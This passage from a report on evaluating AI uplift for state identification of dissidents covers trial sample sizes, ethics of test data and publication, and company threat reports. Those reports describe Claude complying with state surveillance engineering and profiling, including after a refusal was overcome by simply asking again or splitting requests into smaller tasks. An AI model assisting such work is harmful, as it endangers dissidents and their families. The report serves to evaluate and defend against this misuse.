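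Rounded up, that is 79 people. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, known as the trial's power. The terms in the second bracket measure how much results vary by chance within each group. Other assumptions give very different answers:

| Success without model | Success with model | Significance level | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 5% | 79 |
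| 20% | 40% | 0.5% | 134 |
| 20% | 30% | 5% | 291 |
| 5% | 10% | 5% | 432 |

The stricter level in the second row comes from *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, which recommends it for new claims about AI's effects because false positives can mislead a young field.

The last row shows why the laboratory trial had too little statistical power: its tasks were much harder than the pilot had suggested. Hong and colleagues expected success rates of 18.8% and 40.4% and calculated that they needed about 75 people per group. With 79 people per group and true success rates of 5% and 10%, a trial would detect the doubling only about 22% of the time. Evaluators should therefore run a larger pilot and adjust the difficulty of the accounts until about a fifth of participants succeed without a model.

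Detecting an effect takes fewer people than showing that it is meaningful. If a trial with 79 people per group found exactly the expected gap of 20 points, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 6 to 34 points, which excludes zero but not a gap of 10 points. If a meaningful gap had to exceed 10 points and the true gap were 20, the evaluators would need about 314 people per group to have an 80% chance of showing that the gap was meaningful.

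Including both novices and trained analysts doubles the total, so the basic trial needs 316 people. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants. Testing whether novices gain more than trained analysts requires even more people, because the difference between two uplifts is estimated less precisely than either one. Even if the two uplifts differed by 20 points, the trial would need about 157 people per group, or 628 in total.

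A crossover design needs fewer people. Each analyst works on one batch with the model and another without it, in random order, so differences in skill between analysts largely cancel out. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a study of programmers fixing security flaws, calculated that 60 participants would be enough to detect a medium-sized effect with this design. However, an analyst who has the model first may learn a method from it and reuse that method in the session without the model, which would make the uplift look smaller. Crossover may still be the only affordable choice for trained analysts, who are scarce and expensive.

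### Training and refusals

A trial's results depend on both how good the model is and how well people use it. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training, but 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image, even though photographs can help a model diagnose a failed experiment. An official who had used a model every day for six months would probably get more out of it than someone who had just finished a short course.

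One remedy is to train all participants for a week before assigning them to groups, then test them on practice accounts. *Helpful or Harmful?* excludes anyone who fails both of its training exercises. The training should cover the conventional tools as thoroughly as the language model, since a control group that can't use its software properly would exaggerate the measured uplift.

The evaluators also have to decide whether to leave refusals on. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous exchanges. Such a trial estimates how much a model could help a state that gets around the safeguards or has an open-weight model that doesn't refuse. With refusals on, the trial estimates the effect of the product as sold. Zhang and colleagues left the safeguards on, and about 90% of the participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past them.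 Some may never have triggered a refusal, because exam questions about biology look less alarming than a request to build a weapon.

How often a model refuses can also change during a trial. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun refusing far more often after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available. Evaluators can avoid this by getting the developer to guarantee access to a fixed version, or by running an open-weight model on their own computers.

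### The strength of the baseline

Nitzl and colleagues compared their software with keyword search, which is a weak baseline for a well-equipped agency. Better resources can eliminate the uplift from a model. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, both groups received the scientific paper that contained most of what they needed. The group without models scored 0.58 and the group with models scored 0.53, although the researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions.

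A register of phone subscribers might have the same effect in an identification trial. Evaluators could include one in a random half of the batches and report the uplift with and without it. This would show how much the result depends on legal powers that only some agencies have.

The control group needs as much care as the group that uses the model. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that comparisons between people and AI mean little unless researchers measure the human baseline rigorously and report their methods. Here, that means reporting who the analysts were, which tools they had and how long they had used them.

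Control participants may also use AI secretly. Hong and colleagues blocked it on the laptops they provided and on the network, but 4 of the 76 people in the control group admitted to using it occasionally. Some of the researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggest an amnesty after the trial, so that participants can admit using AI without penalty and evaluators can exclude their results.

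Participants' reluctance to work without AI can make a trial's results unreliable. METR (2026) found that experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. When it repeated the experiment later that year, many programmers didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks for that reason. The new estimates suggested that AI saved time, but METR considers them unreliable because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were probably missing.

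Assigning every analyst the same fixed set of accounts would stop them from choosing tasks, but they could still decline to take part. Fewer should decline if the pay is higher and the trial lasts two days rather than several months.

### How long a result stays current

The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took a four-person team more than a year, according to its co-author's post for METR. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. Participants got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 on day 28 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so the trial measured the effect of a changing set of models. All of those models are now more than a year old.

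The post proposes running a large trial about every six months and using quicker tests for models released in between. The model-only condition suits these quicker tests because evaluators can repeat it on the same secret batches within days of a release. If a new model does much better alone than the trial's model did, the trial's estimate of uplift is probably too low. A similar score does not guarantee that the estimate still holds, because people may have become better at using models since the trial.

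An old result can still be useful if its limits are stated. The guidelines recommend giving the participants, task, model, comparison, period, effect size and confidence interval in one sentence. "AI doubles analysts' output" would fall short because it omits the model, the date and what the analysts used before.

### If models no longer need analysts

An agency may be able to let a model do the whole job, which could make trials with human analysts seem pointless. There is good evidence for this view. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often did better than novices using them. On one set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 0.49 alone, while novices with models scored 0.25. In Lermen and colleagues' experiments, the system chose matches without human help, and agents have named people on the open web for a few dollars per person.

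People still improve on models' results in some tasks, however. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, Zhang and colleagues' novices scored 0.28 with models, compared with 0.21 for the best model alone. This comparison is somewhat uncertain because a few participants found test questions online and the researchers stopped collecting data on the test early. In a search for dissidents, people may add most at the end, when an officer can use registers or a telephone to check a name that the model could only suggest.

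Even if a model could do the whole task alone, the trial would still need a control group, because only a test of analysts with conventional tools can show what an agency could do before it had a model. Evaluators could drop the group that uses the model as an assistant once several trials had shown that analysts add nothing to what the model finds alone. This would halve the number of participants.

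The control group's results also stay useful longer than the other groups' results, because conventional tools improve slowly. Evaluators could use one good measurement of analysts working without AI as the baseline for several generations of models. But METR's experience with programmers suggests this measurement will become harder to make as analysts get used to working with models, so it is worth making soon, even before anyone can afford the full trial.

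## Whose data may be used in tests, and what may be published

The most realistic way to test uplift would be to give a model real activists' anonymous accounts and count how many of the owners it could name. If the model succeeded, the evaluators would have compiled a list of dissidents that a government would want and could obtain through theft or a court order. The model's wrong answers would falsely link other people to dissent. To score the test, the evaluators would also have to ask the people named whether the accounts were theirs, and a message like that could endanger someone whose phone the police monitor.

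Evaluators therefore have to test on other people and judge how far the results apply to dissidents.

### Five sources of test data

| Source | Realism | Consent to the test | Risk to real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers with secret accounts | High, but those with most to lose won't join | Yes | A file linking their names to their accounts |
| People who linked their own accounts | Real posts, by people who weren't hiding | No, but they published the link | Low for them, though wrong guesses name others |
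| Split histories | Real posts, but both parts come from one account | No | Low if the data contain no names |
| Invented people | Depends on how well evaluators invent them | Not needed | Very low without access to the open web |
| Leaked datasets | Highest | No | High |

Volunteers can agree to have a model try to identify them and confirm whether it was right. But recruiting dissidents would mean keeping a file of their names and accounts. It would be safer to recruit people in free countries who keep a pseudonymous account about something harmless, such as a hobby, and try to hide who they are. Researchers could then measure how much recall drops when people are careful, which they can't do with accounts whose owners have linked them to their real identities.

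However, *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012), a guide to computer research ethics funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, points out that one member's consent doesn't cover the rest of a group. An activist who donated a group chat to a test of network analysis would expose everyone in the chat.

Lermen and colleagues split each person's post history into parts, partly because they found few people who link their pseudonymous accounts to other platforms. Such a test needs no names, since the system only has to match one set of posts to another. Split histories also suit tests of false positives, which require far more people than would volunteer. Evaluators can remove one part of a person's history from the list of possible matches and see whether the system wrongly matches the other part to somebody else. Ko and colleagues similarly limited what their Netflix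 test could reveal by having agents find one record among unnamed ones, so a correct answer identified only a row in a table.

Invented people carry the least risk, but Lermen and colleagues consider it unclear how to make them realistic enough for deanonymisation tests. Evaluators could check this by also testing the system on volunteers. If it identified 60% of the invented people but only 20% of careful volunteers, the invented profiles probably reveal too much, and the evaluators could rewrite them. A sensible study might use invented people for most of the work, split histories to measure false positives, and a small group of volunteers to check realism.

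### What published teams chose

ETH Zurich's ethics board approved the study by Lermen and colleagues. The researchers tested no truly pseudonymous accounts on Hacker News or Reddit, and they withheld their agent, prompts, matching code and processed data. The forum profiles were public when the researchers collected them, but someone who later deletes a profile can't delete a copy in a research archive.

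Lermen and colleagues made an exception for the scientists whom Anthropic had interviewed. Those scientists had not revealed their identities, and the researchers accepted nine identifications. They defend the choice by noting that an earlier paper had already carried out a similar attack and that they themselves published no names. There is also a scientific argument for it, because Anthropic had redacted the transcripts itself and the attack therefore tested a real publisher's precautions. Anyone else could have downloaded the same files and tried to identify the scientists.

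The argument against is that people can agree to the release of a transcript without agreeing to be identified. Li points out that Anthropic did not disclose the full consent process. The script for a different group, the general workforce, included an assurance that answers would not be "personally attributed" to participants. Some scientists doubted their own technical skills or criticised colleagues, and some described uses of AI that might break an employer's or a journal's rules.

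An earlier search is also a weak defence for a new one, because a repeat can identify new people. Lermen and colleagues judged that they had found 50% more matches than Li. At least four studies have now searched these interviews, and none had ground truth. Li's original study seems the easiest to justify, because Li alerted the publisher to a weakness one day after the release. Li and colleagues' later test also had a distinct purpose, since they needed findable people to learn whether their rewriting system protected anyone. If Anthropic could still reach the participants, a better repeat would search only for those who agreed, and they could confirm the matches.

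Wen and Li avoided part of this problem in AgentDoxx by starting with people who had publicly introduced themselves on Reddit. This gave them ground truth and a test they could rerun on each new model. But those people had agreed to answer questions on a forum, and a model then invented interviews with them. Wen and Li warn readers not to treat the generated answers as the person's views or experiences.

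AgentDoxx attributes invented interviews to real people, and human readers couldn't tell them from real interviews. If one about using AI at work leaked, it might cause little trouble. This method would be dangerous in a test about dissent, because an invented interview in which a real journalist criticises the government could be mistaken for a confession. A benchmark on dissidents should therefore invent the people as well as their words, even though it would lose the real web pages that made AgentDoxx useful for testing search.

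### What ethics review covers

In the United States, studies that fall under a federal regulation, the Common Rule, may need review by a university's ethics board. As Boustead and Herr (2020) explain in *Analyzing the Ethical Implications of Research Using Leaked Data*, the rule covers research at federally funded institutions that involves living people or identifiable private information about them. It exempts research on existing records that are public or that concern people nobody can identify.

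A deanonymisation study can appear to qualify for exemption on both grounds, because the posts are public and nobody knows at the start who wrote them. If the study identifies the writers, the second ground no longer applies. The review board at Northeastern University treated both AgentDoxx and the test of AURA, the rewriting system, as exempt. An AI company that tests its own model may not be covered by the rule at all.

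A better starting question, from *The Menlo Report*, is whether the work could harm people, even those who don't count as "human subjects". The report has four principles. Respect for persons covers consent, and also requires researchers to consider people they aren't studying but may affect, including anyone a model wrongly names. Beneficence means weighing probable harms against probable benefits. Justice rules out targeting people arbitrarily for attributes such as religion or political affiliation. Respect for law and public interest requires researchers to be open about their methods and accountable for what they do.

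An American board can waive consent if the research poses minimal risk, doesn't harm participants' rights or welfare, and could not practicably be done without the waiver. Where appropriate, researchers must also inform people afterwards. A search for real dissidents would fail the first condition, but the board has to recognise the risk. *The Menlo Report* acknowledges that boards with little technical expertise may wrongly exempt a study. It also advises against assuming that data are exempt just because they are publicly accessible.

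*Ethical issues in research using datasets of illicit origin* (Thomas, Pastrana and colleagues, 2017) describes an ethics board at Cambridge that includes computing specialists and aims to answer simple cases within five working days. A company without a board could ask an outside one to review its plan, since researchers tend to be biased judges of their own ethics.

### Data-protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, gives extra protection to information about political opinions. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues guidance on it, explained how the law applies to research in *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), a draft for public consultation. Researchers can use information about political opinions if European or national law authorises it or if the people concerned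 give explicit consent. They may also be able to use information that people have "manifestly made public", for example on social media.

A critic who posts under a pseudonym has made an opinion public, but arguably not their identity as its author. A successful test reveals that identity. The exception therefore seems to fit people who linked their own accounts much better than people who hid the link, though a regulator might interpret it differently.

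The draft also allows researchers to use directly identifying data only when strictly necessary and proportionate. That would be hard to show if data about invented people could answer the same question. Commercial research can qualify for the GDPR's research provisions, but only if it is genuinely scientific. Separate guidelines on anonymisation may matter more for redacted transcripts. They were unfinished in April 2026, when the EDPB set up a team to speed up work on them.

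*Re-identification of de-identified personal data* (2018), a section of Britain's Data Protection Act, makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly re-identify such data without the consent of the organisation that de-identified them. *Part 6 Enforcement* (2018) of the same Act provides a defence for people who test how well the de-identification works. The tester must intend no damage or distress, reasonably believe that the test is in the public interest, and notify the organisation or the regulator without undue delay, within 72 hours where feasible. The offence fits a redacted interview dataset better than a forum account whose owner chose a pseudonym.

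The rules on using people's data vary with the country where the researchers work, but the danger to dissidents and their families depends on where they live. *Ethical conundrums* (Waldek, Ballsun-Stanton and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers in the United States and Canada can often treat online data as public and skip ethics review, whereas those in Australia, Britain and the EU must show how they will protect it. An international team should follow the strictest rules that apply to any of its members.

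### The dispute over leaked data

Ministries search leaked files, so leaked files would make a realistic test. Researchers in other fields already use them. Thomas and colleagues reviewed more than 20 papers based on data of illicit origin and found that few recorded approval from an ethics board and that none of the researchers had obtained consent.

Ienca and Vayena argue in *Is it ethical to use hacked data in scientific research?* (2021) that studies using hacked data may be lawful if the researchers took no part in the hack, but that being lawful doesn't make them ethical. Boustead and Herr accept that some leaks provide knowledge unavailable elsewhere, such as diplomatic cables that reveal a government's private negotiating position. They still advise review boards to be extremely reluctant to treat private information as public just because a thief posted it.

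Waldek and colleagues obtained approval to study hacked data from Iron March and Gab, two platforms associated with far-right extremists. They used Ienca and Vayena's six criteria, which cover the balance of risks and benefits, the uniqueness of the data, consent, traceability, privacy and board approval. The researchers argued that no other source could replace the data, and that asking for consent would do more harm than good because they would first have had to identify thousands of users. They looked for patterns of behaviour and tried to avoid identifying anyone.

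Opponents reply that using stolen data violates the victims a second time and may encourage more theft. After hackers published the customer files of Ashley Madison, a site for people seeking affairs, exposure led to suicides and to imprisonment in countries that ban homosexuality. Even seeking consent can mean using the leak. For *Anatomy of a High-Profile Data Breach* (2023), researchers used email addresses from a leak of crypto-wallet customer data to invite the victims to a survey.

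The case for studying Gab doesn't apply to a deanonymisation test. Its main safeguard was to avoid identifying people, and the purpose of such a test is to identify them. The data would also fail the criterion of uniqueness, because evaluators can invent a customer database with similar faults. Two researchers who decided against using hacked data from the funding site Patreon explained that "we want this data but we don't need it". In an example close to a deanonymisation test, Boustead and Herr say that training an algorithm on leaked messages to identify LGBTQ people by their writing should raise serious ethical concerns.

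Using leaked data only to measure error rates is easier to defend. Researchers could count the misspelled names, empty fields and duplicate entries in a leak, then invent records with the same error rates. Only the counts would leave the secure computer. But the victims of the leak may object even to that. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (2023) describes an imaginary case in which job applicants want every copy of their stolen data deleted, while researchers want to use it to check a hiring system for bias. Evaluators of record linkage can often avoid this conflict by using lawfully available voter lists, which contain many of the same errors.

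### Safeguards for an uplift trial

A trial with an invented population still carries some risk, because an agent with access to the open web could match an invented nurse to a real one. The evaluators should run the trial on computers with no outside connection and include an invented web for the agent to search. They can run an open-weight model on such a system themselves, but they need the developer's help to run a closed one. The invented web would be smaller and tidier than the real one, so the results might overstate how easy the search would be on the real web.

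The team also needs a stopping rule in case an analyst sees the name of a real person who hasn't consented. The analyst should stop work on that account and tell a supervisor without looking the person up, because checking whether the name is right would complete the identification. The supervisor should pause the batch until the team knows how the name got there, and should report the incident to the ethics board, which can halt the trial.

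Whether to warn the person is a harder decision. A warning could help someone whom a state could find the same way, but it could also frighten them or leave a trace on their phone. The team should agree on a procedure with a human rights organisation before the trial begins. Once the team has decided, it should delete the name.

*The Menlo Report* recommends destroying risky data after a limited period for checking the results. In this kind of study, the evaluators should destroy the profiles, embeddings and search logs as well as the names, because a description of someone's job and career can be enough to find them again. The evaluators can keep the invented records for later trials.

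The analysts also need vetting, because they will leave the trial with a skill they could sell. The team should check them for ties to security agencies and surveillance contractors, and have them sign terms that forbid reusing the methods. Thomas and colleagues discuss a similar proposal to share sensitive data only with verified researchers under a written policy, though none of the papers they reviewed had done this. Analysts will still remember what worked, so the safest trial would give them only tools that are already on sale. A trial that switches off a model's refusals goes beyond that and needs stricter vetting.

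Evaluators should show the test design to people from at-risk communities while it can still be changed. Boustead and Herr recommend consulting them because outsiders find the dangers hard to anticipate. Data that seem only embarrassing in one country can get people killed in another. Thomas and colleagues give the example of the Philippines in 2016, where suspected drug users risked being killed without trial, so records from an online drug market would have needed special care. Evaluators could work through exile and press-freedom organisations so that they don't have to keep another list of dissidents.

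Developers should get the detailed findings before the public does. Before publishing, Li sent Anthropic the method and a few examples, and suggested that it take the dataset down or ask participants for consent again. Anthropic clarified the dataset's description but had taken no further action by 8 January 2026. Evaluators should therefore set a publication date in advance, perhaps 60 days after they notify the developer, so that an unhelpful reply can't delay the warning indefinitely. Early notice achieves less with an open-weight model, because the developer can't change copies that people have already downloaded.

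### Warning targets without instructing their pursuers

Lermen and colleagues defend publication by arguing that any moderately sophisticated actor could already do what they did. If researchers stay silent, capable agencies are barely hindered, and their potential targets keep posting in the belief that a pseudonym protects them. Li makes a similar argument and judges the added risk limited.

The main counterargument, from *The Menlo Report*, is that malicious actors also read published research and may exploit a weakness before anyone else can fix it. This concern is particularly serious for deanonymisation because, while faulty software can be repaired, an activist can't withdraw ten years of comments that a state has already copied. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that a warning can also do harm by scaring people into silence.

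The two sides are partly arguing about different information. A potential target needs to know how often identification succeeds, which details give people away and which defences work. A pursuer benefits most from working code, prompts and settings. Both Li and Lermen et al. published the information targets need and withheld most of the code, prompts and settings. Withholding these makes little difference to a rich state with its own engineers, but it may hinder a provincial office or a lone harasser who couldn't build the system.

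Some findings help both those who want to identify dissidents and those who want to protect them. An agency can use a ranking of models to choose one, but the public can also use it to see which developers have neglected the problem. Wen and Li named the models they tested, which seems defensible because an agency could easily produce its own ranking. Li and colleagues released the code for AURA, although a pursuer could use its first step to work out which details make a person findable. An organisation that wants to protect a witness needs that step just as much.

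Evaluators who justify publishing their results as a warning to people at risk need to make sure the warning reaches them. A security service can pay someone to read technical papers in English, but a factory worker who posts about strikes in another language will probably never see one. Evaluators should therefore budget for advice in the relevant languages and distribute it through groups that already train activists and journalists.

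Withholding work prevents other researchers from checking it. For example, an outsider can't rerun Lermen and colleagues' system to find out why two of its recall figures disagree. Wen and Li have also withheld their transcripts and answers, but they are designing a hosted service that would let researchers run tests under controlled access. For an uplift trial, an independent team could repeat the analysis inside the closed system, under the same written terms as the original analysts, and publish any figures it could not reproduce.

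## What companies have reported about state-linked misuse

A threat report is a developer's account of users it banned for breaking its rules. The developer can see what those users typed and uploaded and what the model produced, so it can describe a real security office at work, which a trial with hired analysts can only imitate. But the developer can report only on users it detects, and it chooses which of them to write about. Anthropic describes the cases in its September 2026 report as its most notable and novel finds rather than as typical misuse.

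Anthropic found the surveillance operations in that report between January and July 2026. The operators included Chinese and Iranian security bodies, contractors and a commercial surveillance vendor. None of them used Anthropic's most capable models.

### Sorting bulk data

In Iran, an organisation with seven departments used Claude to run a network analysis of 155,216 tweets. The analysis named 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. Anthropic has high confidence that the organisation worked with Iran's paramilitary and domestic security agencies.

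The analysis identified 39 accounts, which may or may not have shown their owners' names. Anthropic doesn't report how many of them actually belonged to the opposition, how many the analysts already knew about, or how many opposition accounts the analysis missed. If the accounts had large followings, older software could probably have found most of them.

The operator of a commercial platform gave Claude about 25 social media posts at a time and asked for each poster's location, demographic group and political leanings, with a confidence rating for each. At that rate, a million posts would take 40,000 requests, which a program could send without supervision. Anthropic traced the work to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor, or someone acting for it. The platform was still being piloted when Anthropic banned the account.

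An operation aimed at Uyghurs in Syria most closely resembled the tasks researchers have tested. The operator, probably a contractor for Chinese state security, used other tools to extract messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. The operator then used Claude to link identities across platforms, map networks and identify people who might be vulnerable to pressure, for example because they were short of money. The operator also looked for people with relatives still in Xinjiang, the Uyghur region of China, where the authorities could reach the family.

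Some of the targets belonged to armed units in the Syrian army, so they were not dissidents in the sense used here, but the same operator also monitored Uyghur journalists abroad. Anthropic doesn't report how many identities Claude linked or how many of those links were correct. A wrong link could lead to pressure on the family of someone who had never joined any of the groups.

### Writing dossiers and briefings

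Another Chinese operation compiled dossiers on Catholic cardinals, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhist groups and followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. The operator supplied sources in several languages, and Claude turned them into Chinese-language files with standard headings, including one for possible leverage over the person. According to Anthropic, this kind of religious-affairs work once took many teams of analysts, but a single office using an AI assistant now produces thousands of investigations a month.

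Most of the targets Anthropic lists were public figures, and a dossier starts from a name. Compiling one is therefore closer to the experiment by Chen and colleagues than to deanonymisation. In that experiment, an agent collected about six times as many facts about a named person as human experts did in roughly the same time. This result makes a large saving in labour plausible, although the experts were not intelligence analysts with templates and years of files.

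A second group of Chinese accounts worked on what officials call "stability maintenance", the suppression of unrest and dissent. A police academy student got Claude to produce guidance that named ten private citizens for "control". This could mean intercepting them before they filed a petition, summoning them for questioning or watching their movements. The material the student supplied may have contained the names, in which case Claude sorted known people into categories and didn't identify anyone.

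A local state security bureau in the same group used Claude for daily briefings on dissidents abroad. It asked for the gathering point and route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, and it turned its method into a manual on using AI. Experiments seldom capture how methods spread among colleagues in this way. One officer who is good with models can write instructions for colleagues who have never used one, so a bureau's gain may depend more on its best user than its average user.

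In one modest case that Anthropic reported, a contractor probably serving Chinese government clients had Claude process 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day, score them for political sensitivity and rewrite them as official briefings. One person with the right languages could read 30 articles in a day, so Claude probably saved the contractor a few salaries. Anthropic found no novel capabilities in the case but included it because the work had become part of an office routine.

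### Building surveillance systems

A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. According to Anthropic, the platform collects calls, texts and call records, matches people against the national biometric register and recognises the same voice on different SIM cards. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the consultant had the warrant check removed from the component that writes a dossier on any phone number.

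Voice matching could matter particularly for dissidents, because an agency that can look up the owner of every phone number may still fail to find someone who borrows a SIM card. A system that recognised the speaker would remove much of that protection. Nobody has published how well the Malian system recognises speakers. The 25 million figure describes the platform's reach, and Anthropic doesn't report how many people the security service has looked up or whether it has arrested any of them as a result.

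An Iranian unit in Qom used Claude for its software engineering. The unit built tools to unmask users of a messaging service and find the owners of phone numbers. It also built a browser extension, disguised as a prayer-times utility, that collected identities from social networks. Once built, such tools can identify people without a language model, so Claude's contribution was to save programming time.

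The Qom unit and the organisation that analysed the tweets shared no code or staff, but both used Claude to fix the same problems with a central case-management system. Each person's file had fields for national identity number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and a tab labelled "action". Evaluators designing a trial would probably not have thought to include fixing an awkward government database.

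### Working in a language the operator doesn't know

The operator who targeted Uyghurs in Syria spoke no Arabic. Claude wrote messages in Syrian dialect and translated the replies as they arrived. It also acted as an Arabic-speaking expert, checking whether the messages were convincing. Over several days, the operator tried to recruit people to inform on Uyghur units and offered some of them money. Anthropic reports no successful recruitments.

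Most published experiments on identification used English, so this case is useful evidence that operators work across languages. It doesn't show how often Claude misread a joke, a nickname or a threat, and an operator who can't read the replies would struggle to notice these mistakes.

### Testing speed, scale and depth

Anthropic assesses uplift by speed, scale and depth, a scheme it sets out in its chapter on cyberattacks. In surveillance, speed could mean fewer hours per dossier, scale more people watched, and depth more correct detail about each person. To measure any of these, we need to know how the same surveillance office performed before it used a language model.

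| Case | Reported work with Claude | Reported comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Religious-affairs dossiers | One office, thousands of investigations a month | "Many teams" of analysts, with no staff numbers or earlier output |
| Recruitment in Syria | Several days of messages in dialect | The operator knew no Arabic |
| Malian platform | One consultant, about 25 million SIM cards | No estimate of the team or time otherwise needed |
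| Iranian tweet analysis | 39 accounts from 155,216 tweets | None |
| News briefings | 15 to 30 or more articles a day | None |

Only the religious-affairs case compares an office before and after, and the missing figures could change the result tenfold. If five people now produce 3,000 investigations a month, each produces 600. If 50 analysts previously produced the same total, each produced 60, so output per person has risen tenfold. If they produced only 300 in total, it has risen a hundredfold. Neither figure would measure uplift if an investigation once involved weeks of interviews but is now a two-page summary.

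The comparison also appears only in Anthropic's overview of trends. The detailed case study describes one operator doing the work of a team, which is a judgement about how many people the work would otherwise have needed. Anthropic's Jacob Klein made the same judgement when he told Axios that individual employees and contractors can now automate work that once took teams of analysts. He may well be right, but his statement comes from the same investigations, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

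The Syrian case has a clearer baseline, because an operator who knows no Arabic can't write convincing messages in a Syrian dialect unaided. The model made this possible for that operator. The uplift for the agency behind the operator was probably smaller, since it could have hired an interpreter or used ordinary translation software and accepted clumsier messages.

In Mali, one person evidently did a great deal of engineering. An experienced software firm could estimate how many programmers and months the same platform would have taken without AI. That estimate would roughly measure the labour saved, but not how many more people the state could find.

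Depth is the hardest of the three to judge, because extra detail in a dossier helps an agency only if it is true. None of the surveillance cases includes an error rate. Anthropic could check some claims about public figures, but often only the agency or the person targeted would know whether a private identification was right. Evaluators therefore can't calculate precision or recall from these cases, even though the cases involve exactly the users they worry about.

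### Refusals during real operations

Claude declined several requests from the operator targeting Uyghurs for help with covert interrogation and with inventing large numbers of personas. It also refused the Iranian units' explicit requests for profiling and propaganda. Another Iranian user was building spyware for use against people in Iran, and Claude refused nine out of ten of that user's openly malicious requests. Anthropic found its safeguards less consistent when the user split the work into smaller tasks.

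Claude first refused to give the police academy student guidance on the ten citizens, then gave it when the student asked again. In another of the "stability maintenance" cases, Claude complied over many sessions and no safeguard intervened. It also complied with many of the Iranian units' requests for surveillance software.

This fits the results of Hall's Dictatorship Eval, in which Claude resisted every open request for repression but completed almost all of the coding tasks. The agreement is useful because Hall invented the scenarios, and a critic could have objected that real officials don't work that way. But Anthropic gives no counts apart from the nine in ten figure, so nobody can calculate how often Claude refused surveillance work overall. The cases also leave out any official who gave up after one refusal and never attracted an investigator's attention.

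### OpenAI's disclosures

OpenAI had described similar engineering work more than a year earlier in *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025). A group of users, probably from China, used ChatGPT to write sales pitches and correct code for a social media monitoring tool. The tool was supposed to find calls to attend human rights protests and pass them to the Chinese authorities. They claimed that its findings had reached Chinese embassies and intelligence agents in several Western countries, but OpenAI could not verify this.

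The code mostly specified Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, to read the posts. The Malian platform also uses a strong commercial model to help build the system and a local model to run it. The commercial model's developer can interrupt the building stage by closing an account. How well the finished system finds people depends on the local model, so evaluators need to test open-weight models on bulk data even if most of the reported misuse involves commercial ones.

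OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes two unusually direct attempts to identify critics. One user asked ChatGPT who funded an X account that criticised the Chinese government, and another asked who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned only public information, which included neither the funders nor the organisers. OpenAI doesn't explain whether the model restricted its answers or the names were unavailable. These two failures, by models from 2025, are also weak evidence about current agents, which can run many searches and check their results.

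ChatGPT helped a third user with a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and give a warning when Uyghurs whom the police considered high-risk were travelling. This is record linkage, which needs no language model if both sets of records contain identity numbers. OpenAI could not determine whether anyone built the system.

In 2025 OpenAI thought this activity came from individuals and did not reflect large-scale adoption by institutions. Anthropic's cases from 2026 include an office manual and daily automated reports. Government use may have become more organised over that time, but the contrast is only suggestive because the two companies have different customers and may look for different things.

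OpenAI was also cautious about uplift. Its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) observed that malicious users were adding AI to their existing ways of working. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*, the company concluded that most of these users were moving faster without gaining new offensive capabilities. That conclusion covers scams and cyberattacks as well as surveillance.

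OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an unplanned case that is the nearest thing to a control condition in these reports. In mid-October 2025, a user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit a Japanese politician who was soon to become prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI then found posts online that matched the status report.

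So the agency could run the campaign without ChatGPT's help in planning it. This is evidence that ChatGPT would have added little for this one user, who described having hundreds of staff and locally run Chinese models. A small provincial office might have given up after the refusal. The campaign aimed to influence opinion, and the posts OpenAI found attracted almost no attention, so we can't tell whether a plan from ChatGPT would have made it more effective.

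The same user's status reports mentioned more than 100 tactics for identifying, pressuring and silencing critics. One was a website that published personal information about more than 20 dissidents. OpenAI matched the user's description to a site it had linked to a Chinese influence network in May 2024. The match is rare corroboration that an operation exposed real people, but nothing in OpenAI's account indicates that a language model helped identify them, so it is not evidence of uplift.

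Later disclosures contain less about surveillance. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a user who asked ChatGPT to design a system to collect "harmful" posts by "key persons" and send out warnings. ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing data, which any database textbook could probably have provided, and no ideas for collecting it. The two most recent reports, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026), are about influence operations.

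### The Citizen Lab researchers' analysis

*How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression* (2026), by Citizen Lab researchers Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen, analyses Anthropic's cases from the perspective of the people targeted. The Citizen Lab is a University of Toronto group that studies digital threats to civil society. The anoni.net community's summary, *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), sets out the four changes the researchers see.

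Models can lower the cost of digital repression by replacing some of the linguists, analysts and engineers it used to require. They can also assemble scattered information that exiles leave online into files on their contacts, politics and whereabouts. Fixed workflows then let a few employees supervise a steady flow of reports. The results can support physical surveillance, coercion and the recruitment of informants.

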